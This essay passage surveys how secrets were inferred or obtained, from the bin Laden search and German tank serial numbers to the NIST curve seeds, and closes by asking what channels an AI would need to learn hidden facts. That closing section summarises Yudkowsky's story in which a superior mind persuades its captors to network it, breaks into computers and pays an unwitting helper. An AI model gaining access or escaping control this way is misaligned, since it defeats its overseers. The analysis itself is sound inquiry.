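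The reply also played down the old telephone number, which the CIA had never linked to any of bin Laden's hiding places. But in October 2013 the agency acknowledged that the voice recordings it used in 2009 had come from that telephone. Information from prisoners was probably important in deciding whom to look for, but there is little evidence that the CIA had to torture anyone to get it.

### Hersh's account of an informant

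In May 2015 the journalist Seymour Hersh gave a different account in *The Killing of Osama bin Laden*, in the London Review of Books. He wrote that a former senior Pakistani intelligence officer had walked into the American embassy in Islamabad in August 2010 and offered to reveal bin Laden's location for the reward. Hersh also wrote that Pakistani intelligence had been holding bin Laden prisoner, and that the story of the courier was a cover.

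An informant of this kind was plausible, since Asset X's handler had reminded him of a $25 million reward for Mohammed. Democracy Now!'s *Seymour Hersh Details Explosive Story* cited an NBC report in which three intelligence sources supported the claim about a Pakistani informant. But NBC later changed its report to say that the informant had helped the search but had not revealed where bin Laden was.

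The White House said the raid was solely an American operation. Peter Bergen, who wrote a book on the search, judged Hersh's account false in *Was there a cover-up in bin Laden killing?* (2015). He later argued that the official version could be false only if a very large number of participants and officials had agreed to lie. Hersh's main named source, the retired Pakistani intelligence chief Asad Durrani, reportedly told Bergen that he had no evidence that Pakistan knew where bin Laden was. An interviewer put this to Hersh in WNYC Studios' *Sy Hersh On His "Counter-Narrative"*. In *3 Reasons to Be Skeptical of Seymour Hersh's Account*, Kugelman questions both the sourcing and the substance. Early 2011 was also a bad time for the American and Pakistani governments to plan a secret joint operation, because they were in a bitter dispute over a CIA contractor who had shot two men dead in Lahore.

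The CIA's cables are better evidence. In 2007 and 2008 its officers were already writing about the courier, al-Kuwaiti, as a way to reach bin Laden, so nobody could have invented him in 2010 to hide an informant. The Senate committee, which had good reason to expose a CIA falsehood, found these cables and accepted that the courier had led to the house. Hersh is therefore very probably wrong that an informant simply gave the CIA the address. An informant may still have helped with the last step, because the public record of August 2010 is very short and partly blacked out, and the cables cannot rule it out.

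### What the compound revealed

The house in Abbottabad was large and expensive, but it had no telephone or internet connection. Its outer walls were up to 18 feet high. The residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. Besides the families of al-Kuwaiti and his brother, a third family lived there, and its members hardly ever went out. Satellites photographed a man walking in the yard, but analysts could not see his face.

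The CIA says that information from prisoners helped it interpret these observations. One prisoner had said that al-Kuwaiti's first child was a daughter born around 2002, which matched a child at the compound. Others had said that bin Laden would have few guards, rarely move and not leave the house. Two had guessed that his youngest wife was with him.

Much of this also fitted other explanations. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that the occupant could have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. In an invented example, analysts who know only that al-Kuwaiti lived there give a 20 per cent chance that he was hiding bin Laden, a 20 per cent chance that he was hiding another wanted man, and a 60 per cent chance that he was hiding nobody. There is a 90 per cent chance that a household hiding either wanted man would live in such seclusion, and a 10 per cent chance that a household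 hiding nobody would. The high walls and burned rubbish then raise the chance of bin Laden to about 43 per cent, but they raise the chance of another wanted man by the same amount.

Suppose the unseen family matches what is known of bin Laden's, and that the probability of such a match is 0.8 if he is there and 0.2 if he is not. The chance that he is there then rises to 75 per cent. Analysts can use the second clue to distinguish bin Laden from other fugitives, which they could not do with the first, however carefully they studied it.

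The CIA tried to use DNA to establish whether bin Laden was living in the compound. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, hoping to obtain DNA from the compound's children and compare it with that of bin Laden's relatives, but the attempt failed. Pakistan arrested Afridi after the raid, and in 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in its operations.

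### The odds given to Obama

In March 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was in the house. The leader of the CIA team said 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60 per cent, and attributed the officials' differences to their past experience rather than to different intelligence. His own experience included the failed estimate of Iraq's weapons. Most people said about 80 per cent, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and decided that the odds were about even. After the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation", as WUSF (2014) reported.

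Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of estimates always implies a single figure. If 40 and 80 per cent seem equally plausible, someone who has to decide should act on 60. If the higher figure seems twice as credible, they should act on (80 + 80 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 67. Giving equal weight to the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 produces 69 per cent, well above Obama's figure. They suspect he gave the low estimates too much weight.

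Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the lowest estimate, 40 percent, because it came from a "Red Team" instructed to challenge the evidence. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent. But the leader of the search team, who gave the 95 percent estimate, may have been overconfident after working so closely on the search, and leaving out that estimate as well brings the average back to 70 percent. How to weight the estimates is a matter of judgement, but no reasonable weighting seems to bring the average down to 50 percent.

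Averaging makes sense here because the advisers had all seen much the same evidence. When analysts have different evidence, an average can be badly wrong. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both initially put the chance of war at 5 per cent. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40. An analyst who knew both facts should go higher than either, to about 84 per cent if the two clues are independent. Treating the estimates of Obama's advisers as independent would have meant counting the same intercepts several times, much as officials had done with the reports that seemed to corroborate Curveball.

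In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay takes Obama's "50-50" as an acceptance that the president had to decide without knowing, rather than as a probability of one half. Either way, the gap between 50 and 69 per cent may not have affected the decision. If raiding the wrong house would have done half as much harm as finding bin Laden would have done good, the raid was worthwhile at any probability above one third, so only someone who accepted the lowest estimate would have called it off.

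Obama also had to decide whether to wait for more intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts tell a president how much new information might change their estimate. A DNA sample could have moved the estimated probability that bin Laden was in the compound close to zero or 100 per cent. After the CIA failed to get one, more weeks of watching the compound would probably have changed the estimate little, while giving the secret more time to leak.

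American commandos raided the house in the early hours of 2 May 2011, Pakistani time, and killed bin Laden. DNA tests confirmed his identity. The team leader's estimate of a 95 per cent chance that bin Laden was there had been the closest to the truth. But Morell had also thought his presence more likely than not, so one case cannot show that the team leader's estimate was the best reading of the evidence.

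## Secrets correctly inferred without a spy

People have worked out some well-kept secrets without an informant, though nobody could have deduced the house in Abbottabad that way. In the best-documented cases, they started from something anyone could look up, such as a gap in what a scientific journal published, or from something soldiers had found on a battlefield, such as a number stamped on a gearbox.

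### Serial numbers on German tanks

Early in 1943 economists at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment. German factories numbered many tank parts in the order they made them, so the economists could use the numbers on a few wrecks to estimate how many tanks there were altogether.

In the simplest case, a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and an army captures a random few. If *k* is the number of captured tanks and *m* is the highest serial number among them, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. If the army captures five tanks and the highest serial number is 120, the estimate is 120 + 24 − 1, or 143.

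The factory's latest tank probably has a higher number than any captured one, and the army can estimate how much higher from the gaps in the captured numbers. The highest captured number is 120, and the army has not seen 115 of the numbers below it. These fall into five gaps, one below each captured serial, averaging 23 numbers each. Adding one more average gap to 120 gives an estimate of 143.

Five captured tanks allow only a rough estimate. If the factory had made 220 tanks, there would still be nearly a 5 per cent chance that all five serial numbers were 120 or lower. But if it had made 1,000, the chance would be about 1 in 43,000, so even a small sample is enough to reject a greatly inflated figure.

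The Allies had such figures. Their conventional estimates relied on sources such as agents' reports, prisoners' statements and guesses about factory capacity. After the war, Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) compared both kinds of estimate with the German production records.

| Tanks made in | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional estimate | German records |
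|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The estimate from serial numbers for June 1940 was more than a third too high, but the conventional estimate was eight times the true number. The economists began this work only in 1943, so their estimates for all three months were retrospective. They could correct the Allies' picture of German industry, but too late to help anyone planning a campaign in 1941.

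Real serial numbers were less orderly than the formula requires. Chassis numbers were hard to interpret, and gearbox numbers, which ran in two unbroken sequences, were the most useful. The captured tanks were also not a perfectly random sample, since the newest ones might not have reached the front. The economists could catch some of these errors by comparing several components, even before they had German records to check against.

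For the Panther, a newer German tank, Allied analysts had only 64 wheels, taken from two vehicles. They used the mould numbers on the wheels to estimate how many moulds the Germans were using, and British wheel makers told them how many wheels a mould could produce in a month. They estimated that Germany produced 270 Panthers in February 1944. German records show 276.

This method required soldiers to reach the German tanks and someone to copy down the serial numbers. CIA economists similarly needed attachés with long lenses before they could use the tail numbers of Soviet bombers in a similar way. If the Germans had known about the method, they could easily have spoiled it by skipping numbers at random.

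### Missing papers and rising shares

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, the physicist who wrote to Stalin about the American journals, was serving in the Soviet air force near Voronezh. He went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made two years earlier, that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. He found no response, and almost nothing else on fission. The best-known people in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb.

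Flyorov was right that American physicists were withholding their uranium papers, which they had begun to do in 1940. One physicist's silence would have meant little, since he might have been ill or busy with radar. The silence of a whole field that had produced about a hundred papers in 1939 was much harder to explain. Still, the war had also drawn many physicists into other military work, so Flyorov had good evidence but not proof.

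Flyorov also could not learn from the missing papers how large the American project was, what kind of bomb the Americans were planning or how far they had got. Moscow already had the much more detailed MAUD report, though Flyorov did not know this. American editors might have denied him the clue by continuing to print harmless papers on fission.

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, used public share prices to work out what material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. Colleagues who knew would not tell him, so he listed companies that produced plausible materials and followed their shares. As he remembered it, shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen from two or three dollars to about thirteen within months. He named lithium in a paper for his colleagues, which RAND withdrew within days and destroyed.

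Alchian was right about lithium. On 1 March 1954 the Americans had tested a bomb fuelled with a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Alchian had no informant, but somebody had bought those shares, perhaps suppliers or investors who had noticed unusual orders. He was probably drawing on what insiders knew without having to identify them.

Alchian's paper is lost, so the best evidence that his method could have worked is *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014), in which Joseph Newhard repeated it with historical prices. The company's shares rose 48 per cent within three weeks of the March test and 461 per cent over the year, far more than those of the other candidates. But Newhard, unlike Alchian, knew the answer beforehand. Small mining companies' shares can jump for many reasons. If each of four other companies had a 5 per cent chance of a similar rise unrelated to the bomb, there was a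 nearly one in five chance that at least one of them would have risen and led Alchian to the wrong material.

The Soviets would have learned little from his paper in any case. Their physicists had thought of lithium fuel on their own in the late 1940s, and they used it in the layer-cake bomb they tested in 1953.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Much internet encryption depends on elliptic curves, equations whose points a computer can easily combine but not easily separate. In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, published a set of curves of the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, in which all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The value of *b* came from putting a 160-bit number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, supplied the seeds and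 did not explain them.

Nobody can make a hash function produce a chosen result, so the NSA could not have picked *b* directly. But it could have tried one seed after another until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. There was some reason for suspicion, because the NSA had put a backdoor in another NIST standard, a random number generator, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

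In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Solinas said he had hashed a humorous English message but no longer remembered its exact wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) includes his recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who had written the program, did not remember the details either. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for the original sentences. People hashed many jokes about Bob and Jerry, but no original sentence existed.

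Three years later Anthropic, an AI company, announced that an internal version of its model Claude had found the answer. Owen (2026) explains the method in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Claude set aside the story about the sentence, guessed that the program had used an ordinary random number generator from the C libraries of the 1990s, and looked for signs of one in the seeds. In some seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance. One standard library function always leaves that bit at zero.

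The generator behind that function keeps a 48-bit number, its state, and obtains the next state from the last by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = (*a* × *x*ₙ + *c*) mod 2⁴⁸,

where *a* and *c* are fixed, published constants and "mod 2⁴⁸" means the remainder after division by 2⁴⁸. Anyone who knows one state can calculate all the later ones, and can run the rule backwards just as easily. The seeds of the main curves preserved only some bits of each state, so Claude used a standard mathematical technique called lattice reduction to recover the rest. It then stepped back to the beginning of each run and found that the program had started from the computer's clock.

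Solinas was right about the year but wrong about the method. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began at 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997.

A 160-bit seed can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values, far too many to search. But a program that starts from the clock has only one starting point for each second, and 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. A computer can try every one of them and generate thousands of candidates from each. The people involved had forgotten what they did, but the rule was still in the software manuals and the seeds in the published standard.

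The answer is also easy to check. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program, which reproduced the published seeds. With 10,000 candidates from each of the 63 million starting times, the chance of matching a given seed by accident would be less than 1 in 10³⁶. Anthropic's explanation accounts for ten seeds, five from NIST's standard and five from an older one.

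The discovery also makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda assumes the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) possible seeds. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how an agency might plant a hypothetical weakness, but their method would have needed 2⁷⁰ possibilities, about a trillion times as many.

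The program produced about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA supplied, and nobody knows why the others went unused. For P-256, candidate 876 would also have worked. Valsorda's allowance of 16 candidates is large enough to cover this unexplained selection.

Cook thinks the search was largely brute force, and that guessing what to try was a kind of brute force at a higher level. That is partly true, but the earlier searchers also had plenty of computing power and used it to try English sentences. Their first-hand source apparently had no wish to deceive them, but he sent them the wrong way for years. After enough failures they might have concluded that his memory was at fault, but it was hard to know when to stop because there was always another sentence to try.

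### The NSA's December advisory

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but did not say which. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to infer this from the wording. The agency told operators to look out for all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but accepted RSA, an older system, as a stopgap. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

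These include P-256, which he had recommended less than seven weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, because knowing where a seed came from can rule out a planted weakness but not a weakness that nobody had found yet.

Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. If so, the list is hardly evidence of one.

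A footnote in the advisory gives Valsorda somewhat better support. It allows 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems. Cryptographers have usually rated P-256 as stronger, so it is odd for the NSA to allow RSA at that size while warning against P-256, unless the curve has lost some of its strength. But the agency may have allowed it only because some equipment can use nothing else.

Officials and the companies know what the discoveries are, so this is a secret, not a mystery. Outsiders can't settle it the way they settled the origin of the seeds, because there is no published result to reproduce. Hurst thinks the public wording cannot show which of them is right, and that people should speed up the move either way.

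### Conditions for inferring a secret

The tank numbers and the curve seeds each came from a strict rule, so people who knew the rule could reason backwards from the results. Physicists and investors behave less regularly, so Flyorov and Alchian learned much less. Flyorov could answer yes to one question, and Alchian could pick one name from a short list. John McCone had only a loose rule about why a country installs anti-aircraft missiles, so he could form no more than a strong suspicion from the missiles in Cuba.

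A rule helps an analyst only if the analyst can see some of its results. Soviet missile factories presumably numbered their missiles too, but in 1960 no Western economist could read the numbers. Even a complete set would have shown only how many missiles the factories had made, not how many launchers Soviet leaders had decided to build. American listening stations picked up the pulses of some of the radars described in Tolkachev's papers, but nobody could test a guess about a radar's design without the radar or its drawings.

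Of the secrets that spies stole, bomb designs best meet the conditions for correct inference. The laws of physics determine whether a design works, and the physicists at Livermore could check much of theirs by calculation.

The date of an attack is hard to infer for a different reason. Hitler moved his date from May to June and Hamas postponed twice, and no rule would have told an outsider which day they would settle on. Even if a campaigning season has only perhaps a hundred possible days, an analyst who picked one would have a 1 per cent chance of being right, and could confirm the choice only when it was too late to be useful.

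The CIA could have used a DNA sample to determine whether bin Laden was in the house. But Pakistan has millions of houses, and he was not following a rule that singled out one of them. Even Ghul's largely correct description of the household would have fitted a huge number of places.

People who want to keep a secret can also remove the pattern that would reveal it. Reiter's program produced a traceable number because it used a predictable generator and the clock. Sixty-two rolls of an ordinary die would have been enough for a 160-bit seed, and if nobody had recorded them, no later search could have shown where the number came from.

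## How often human sources and physical access were decisive

Nobody seems to have made a representative count of how often secrets from spies, defectors or reconnaissance were decisive. To make one, a researcher would have to list important decisions, whether or not a spy was involved, then judge what would have happened in each case without the secret. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, finds that scholars of intelligence warning have concentrated on isolated failures and have not agreed on a definition of success. When Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, American intelligence agencies did not systematically check how accurate their own estimates were. Telling whether a report changed a leader's mind is harder still, and Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, concludes that no method of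 judging this is perfect.

The partial evidence suggests that few individual reports were decisive, and that access mattered much more for finding hidden places and numbers than for forecasting political events.

### The main cases compared

The last column of the table shows the results of the counterfactual test. The grades are judgements, and another historian could reasonably raise or lower several of them.

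| Case | Kind of secret | Channel | Earlier analysis | Believed? | Case for decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German invasion, 1941 | Plan and date | Agents in Berlin and Tokyo | Hitler would finish with Britain first | No | None |
| Normandy, 1944 | Place (false) | Double agent | Calais most likely | Yes | Moderate |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Design | Agents at Los Alamos | A bomb was possible | Yes, after checks | Moderate: up to two years saved |
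| First Soviet test, 1949 | Event | Air samples | Mid-1953 most likely | Yes | Strong for the timing of the American response |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1961 | Number and places | Satellites | 50–100 launchers (there were 4) | Mostly | Strong for the estimate, too late for the arms build-up |
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Place | U-2, guided by ground reports | Missiles unlikely | Photographs, at once | Strong for the photographs, weak for the ground reports |
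| Arab attack, 1973 | Date | Agent in Cairo | War unlikely | Yes, on the last night | Strong on the Golan Heights |
| Soviet radars, 1979–85 | Design | Agent in Moscow | Experts disagreed | Yes, after a long delay | Strong for some aircraft programmes |
| Polish martial law, 1981 | Plan | Agent in Warsaw | A way to deter Moscow | Yes, but misread | Weak |
| Soviet war scare, 1983 | Leaders' fears | Agent in the KGB | Mainly propaganda | More in London than in Washington | Weak |
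| Iraqi weapons, 2002–03 | Weapons plants (false) | Fabricator | Iraq might have biological weapons | Yes | Strong for the estimate, weak for the invasion |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | Place | Prisoners, intercepts, surveillance | No location | At odds from 30 to 95 per cent | Strong for the channels together |
| Hamas attack, 2023 | Plan | Hamas document | Hamas unable and unwilling | No | None |

If these grades are right, information was decisive for at least one important matter in seven of the thirteen cases, though in Iraq that information was false. Physical observation was especially useful. Air samples, satellites, the U-2 and the people who followed a courier's car all supplied facts that analysts had been unable to infer.

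Reports about plans and intentions were decisive much less often. Of the five in the table, only Ashraf Marwan's warning in 1973 clearly changed what happened. Stalin and the Israeli officers of 2023 did not believe the warnings they received, Kuklinski's documents gave no date, and Gordievsky's reports encouraged leaders who were already changing course.

Seven out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often secrets matter, because many of these cases are famous because something surprised a government, so it is not surprising that the earlier analysis was so often wrong. If analysts had correctly predicted the size of the Soviet missile force, the satellite pictures of 1961 would have confirmed their figure and few people would write about them.

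### Foiled terrorist plots

Researchers have counted cases more systematically in terrorism, where court records often show how the authorities learned of a plot. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 plots against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010. Police, soldiers or intelligence officers stopped 128 of them, 89 domestic and 39 overseas. Human intelligence helped stop 66 of the domestic plots, or about three quarters, and 14 of the overseas ones. Interception of telephone calls and internet traffic helped stop only 17 of the 128, and interrogation of detainees helped stop 11. In some cases, more than one of these methods contributed.

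Dahl's human sources included undercover agents, informants and members of the public who gave tips, and most were not spies in the usual sense. In 2006, for example, a shop assistant copying a videotape onto a DVD saw men firing what he thought were automatic rifles, and he told the police. The FBI placed two informants among the men and, after 15 months, arrested the men for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base. Dahl concludes that the authorities usually stop a plot by learning exactly what the plotters are doing, and seldom by "connecting the dots" in information they already have.

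Dahl admits that he looked only at attacks that failed. If informants were equally common around attacks that succeeded, finding them in three quarters of the failed ones would not show that they helped. Some of the plots might also have failed without intervention. For example, six men from Lackawanna, New York, had gone to an al-Qaeda training camp, but investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack.

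Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, studied what prompted the investigations of 225 people whom American authorities had charged with terrorism offences, or killed, since September 2001. Tips from families and communities prompted 40 of the investigations, informants 36, and reports of suspicious activity from other people 19, a total of 95, or 42 per cent. NSA surveillance prompted 17, or just under 8 per cent.

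Public records did not reveal how another 62 investigations began. Even if the NSA had started all of them, its share would be 35 per cent, below the lowest possible figure for informants and tips.

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objects that the NSA mostly watches foreigners abroad, so a list of Americans facing criminal charges is the wrong place to look for its successes. When the agency supplies a lead, prosecutors usually present evidence from the FBI instead. Wittes also notes that the 225 people were involved in only 105 separate incidents. For example, the four investigations that Bergen and colleagues trace to the bulk collection of American phone records all came from one case, in which a San Diego cab driver and three others sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

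Wittes is probably right that court records understate the contribution of interception. But while the government was defending the phone records programme, it had every reason to reveal the programme's successes. The NSA's director told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped to prevent over 50 potential attacks, but later accepted that the phone records had been essential in only one or two cases.

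### Warnings that leaders accepted

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared failed warnings with successful ones. He contrasted the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, before which American codebreakers had learned of Japan's plans and their commanders had believed them. He then examined nine more surprise attacks, from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, as well as several terrorist plots.

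Dahl concludes that a warning works when it is precise and leaders are receptive to it. He also rejects Roberta Wohlstetter's argument about signals and noise, because he thinks that before Pearl Harbor the Americans had not collected anything specific enough to act on.

Air University Press's review of Dahl's book calls the nine additional cases cursory and notes that he examines the 1973 war only as an American failure. Burkett (2017), reviewing it for the CIA's journal, makes the more serious objection that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl blames the intelligence for not being clear or specific enough, which would let almost any failure fit his theory. Schulze-Boysen's reports and the Jericho Wall plan were fairly specific, but the people who received them did not believe them.

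### Stolen technology in East Germany

Economists have produced better evidence of cause and effect for stolen designs. Glitz and Meyersson (*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, 2020) used a database of the information that Stasi informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. It contains 189,725 items, according to a 2017 version of the paper. They used keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information gained on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for research spending and for how far behind each industry had started.

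Industries that received more stolen information gained on West Germany. The Stasi may have sent its informants to industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson separately examined information from informants who were already active in 1970 and what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods produced somewhat larger effects than the original one. They also found that a relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gains.

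The size of the overall effect is less certain. In 2017 the economists estimated that West Germany's average productivity lead of 189 per cent in 1989 would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. This implies that espionage raised East German productivity relative to West Germany's by only 2 or 3 per cent. The published version puts the figure at 13.3 per cent. In electronics, the economists estimated in 2017 that the West German lead would have been 562 per cent without espionage, instead of 416.

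Stealing technology also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued that the country's technical espionage ultimately failed for similar reasons. Glitz and Meyersson disagree because the productivity gains were real. But East Germany was still far behind in 1989, so stolen technology slowed its decline in some industries without changing the outcome of the competition.

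### Keegan's argument about war

John Keegan, a British military historian, argued in a 2003 book that intelligence seldom decides wars. He examined campaigns from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet to the Second World War and concluded that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts" (quoted in Warner's review, *Intelligence in War*). Keegan accepted that a commander without intelligence strikes blindly, but he thought that two enemies who want a battle will find each other, and that the result rarely depends on what they knew beforehand.

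Warner, who worked on the staff that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, knows of no historian of intelligence who would disagree. But he points out that Keegan leaves out intelligence for national leaders, which includes most of the cases in the table. A Hoover Institution review adds that Keegan's own examples contradict him. In the American Civil War, Stonewall Jackson held off a much stronger Union army for as long as he knew the ground better. The reviewer also calls Keegan's method almost a tautology, because a battle's outcome has so many causes that a historian can always deny that any one mattered most.

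Keegan asked whether intelligence is the main cause of victory, which is a stricter test than whether the result would have been different without it. If good intelligence raises an army's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent and never does harm, it changes the result of one battle in ten. Keegan would be right that it did not decide the other nine, but a general would still be foolish to go without it.

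### Forecasters without secret access

In 2010 American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on the outcomes of world events. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ended in 2020. The agencies also paid for a forecasting contest between teams of researchers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it with volunteers who had no access to secrets.

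In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top outside forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. A later official comparison of 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 found the project's best method 34.7 per cent more accurate than the classified market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment.

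Arb, a research consultancy, challenged the usual reading of this result in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The analysts' forecasts came from a market with little trading, while the project used an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. When both groups used markets, they did about equally well, and a simple average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agree that no data directly compare the very best outsiders with the analysts.

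If secrets helped much with these questions, even a tie between forecasters with and without access to them would be surprising. But organisers can score a forecast only once the answer is public, so they tend to ask whether something will happen by a certain date, which often even the officials involved do not yet know. A contest like this is unlikely to have included questions about the design of a Soviet radar or the address of a fugitive. The result is fairly good evidence that access adds little to forecasts of public events, but very weak evidence about hidden facts.

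*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports. The reports used phrases such as "likely", so analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate, and reading the reports did not on average improve the readers' own forecasts. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) disputed the comparison. Arb mention Mandel's finding that readers who forecast well themselves also derived accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The results may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

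### Biases in the record

A secret usually becomes famous because it changed something or because ignoring it led to disaster. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 secret reports were decisive, and that historians write about half of these but only one in a hundred of the others. Readers will find about ten of each and may conclude that half of all secret reports are decisive, when the true figure is 2 per cent. Whaley's success rate for deception is probably too high for the same reason.

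Secrecy hides some successes. Dahl quotes Michael Hayden, then head of the NSA, who told Congress that the agency's successes were "generally invisible to the American people". An attack that never happens also attracts little attention. But services have even less reason to publicise an agent they paid for years without learning anything useful. Outsiders can't count the hidden successes or the hidden failures, so they can't tell whether the true success rate is higher than the known one.

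Services also have budgets to defend and agents to recruit, which gives them a reason to praise their own spies. Their readers may overrate secret information. Experiments cited in a comment on Arb's article found that people tend to give it more weight than public information and to think it is of higher quality.

Some of the credit given to spies belongs to intercepted communications. Britain kept its wartime codebreaking secret until the 1970s, so for decades most historians had to explain Allied successes without it. Intercepts also showed the British that the Germans believed Garbo, helped the CIA find bin Laden's courier and revealed the Soviet air force alert of 1983.

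## Which channels an AI would need

To learn the secrets in these cases, governments recruited people, flew aircraft, intercepted messages or collected wreckage from battlefields. An AI that reasoned better than any analyst would need some channel too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some decisive facts, such as the house where a fugitive is hiding, do not follow from the evidence an outsider holds.
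2. More intelligence does not change what follows from that evidence.
3. People have learned such facts through access, by observing them or by finding a source who could.
4. So an AI without access would not know them.

The conclusion is almost true by definition, because an AI that learned the address from a new photograph or a talkative guard would have gained access. It matters in practice only if someone can keep an AI from gaining access, which is much less certain.

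### How much a better reasoner could extract

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about AI, thinks people badly underestimate how much a superior mind could learn from little evidence. In his story *That Alien Message*, stars flicker in a pattern for a month and a half, and humanity receives about four million bits of information. From this message and a few later ones, scientists in a world with many more Einsteins than ours work out much of the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple.

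He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is not correlated with.

Each bit can halve the number of possibilities, so 25 bits, fewer than a computer normally uses to store a four-letter word, are enough to pick one house out of 33 million. The need for correlation is a much stricter limit. Every frame of the falling apple depends on the law of gravity, but the frames would not help an AI find bin Laden's house, because none of them depends on which house he had chosen.

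Yudkowsky could answer that many things are weak clues to the right house, such as deliveries, building permits and electricity bills. Suppose each clue is 10 per cent more likely to appear if bin Laden lives in a particular house than if he does not. Only about 180 independent clues of this kind would raise that house from one in 33 million to an even chance. But somebody would first have to record such details for millions of houses. A superior mind needs less evidence than an analyst, but it still needs evidence that differs from one house to the next. It may find some where people have stopped looking, as Claude did with the curve seeds, so nobody can say in advance exactly which secrets reasoning cannot uncover.

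The characters in the story eventually use ordinary channels. They persuade the aliens to connect them to a network, and they break into computers, read physics papers and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix some vials. The story therefore better illustrates how a clever mind might gain access to such channels than how it could do without them.

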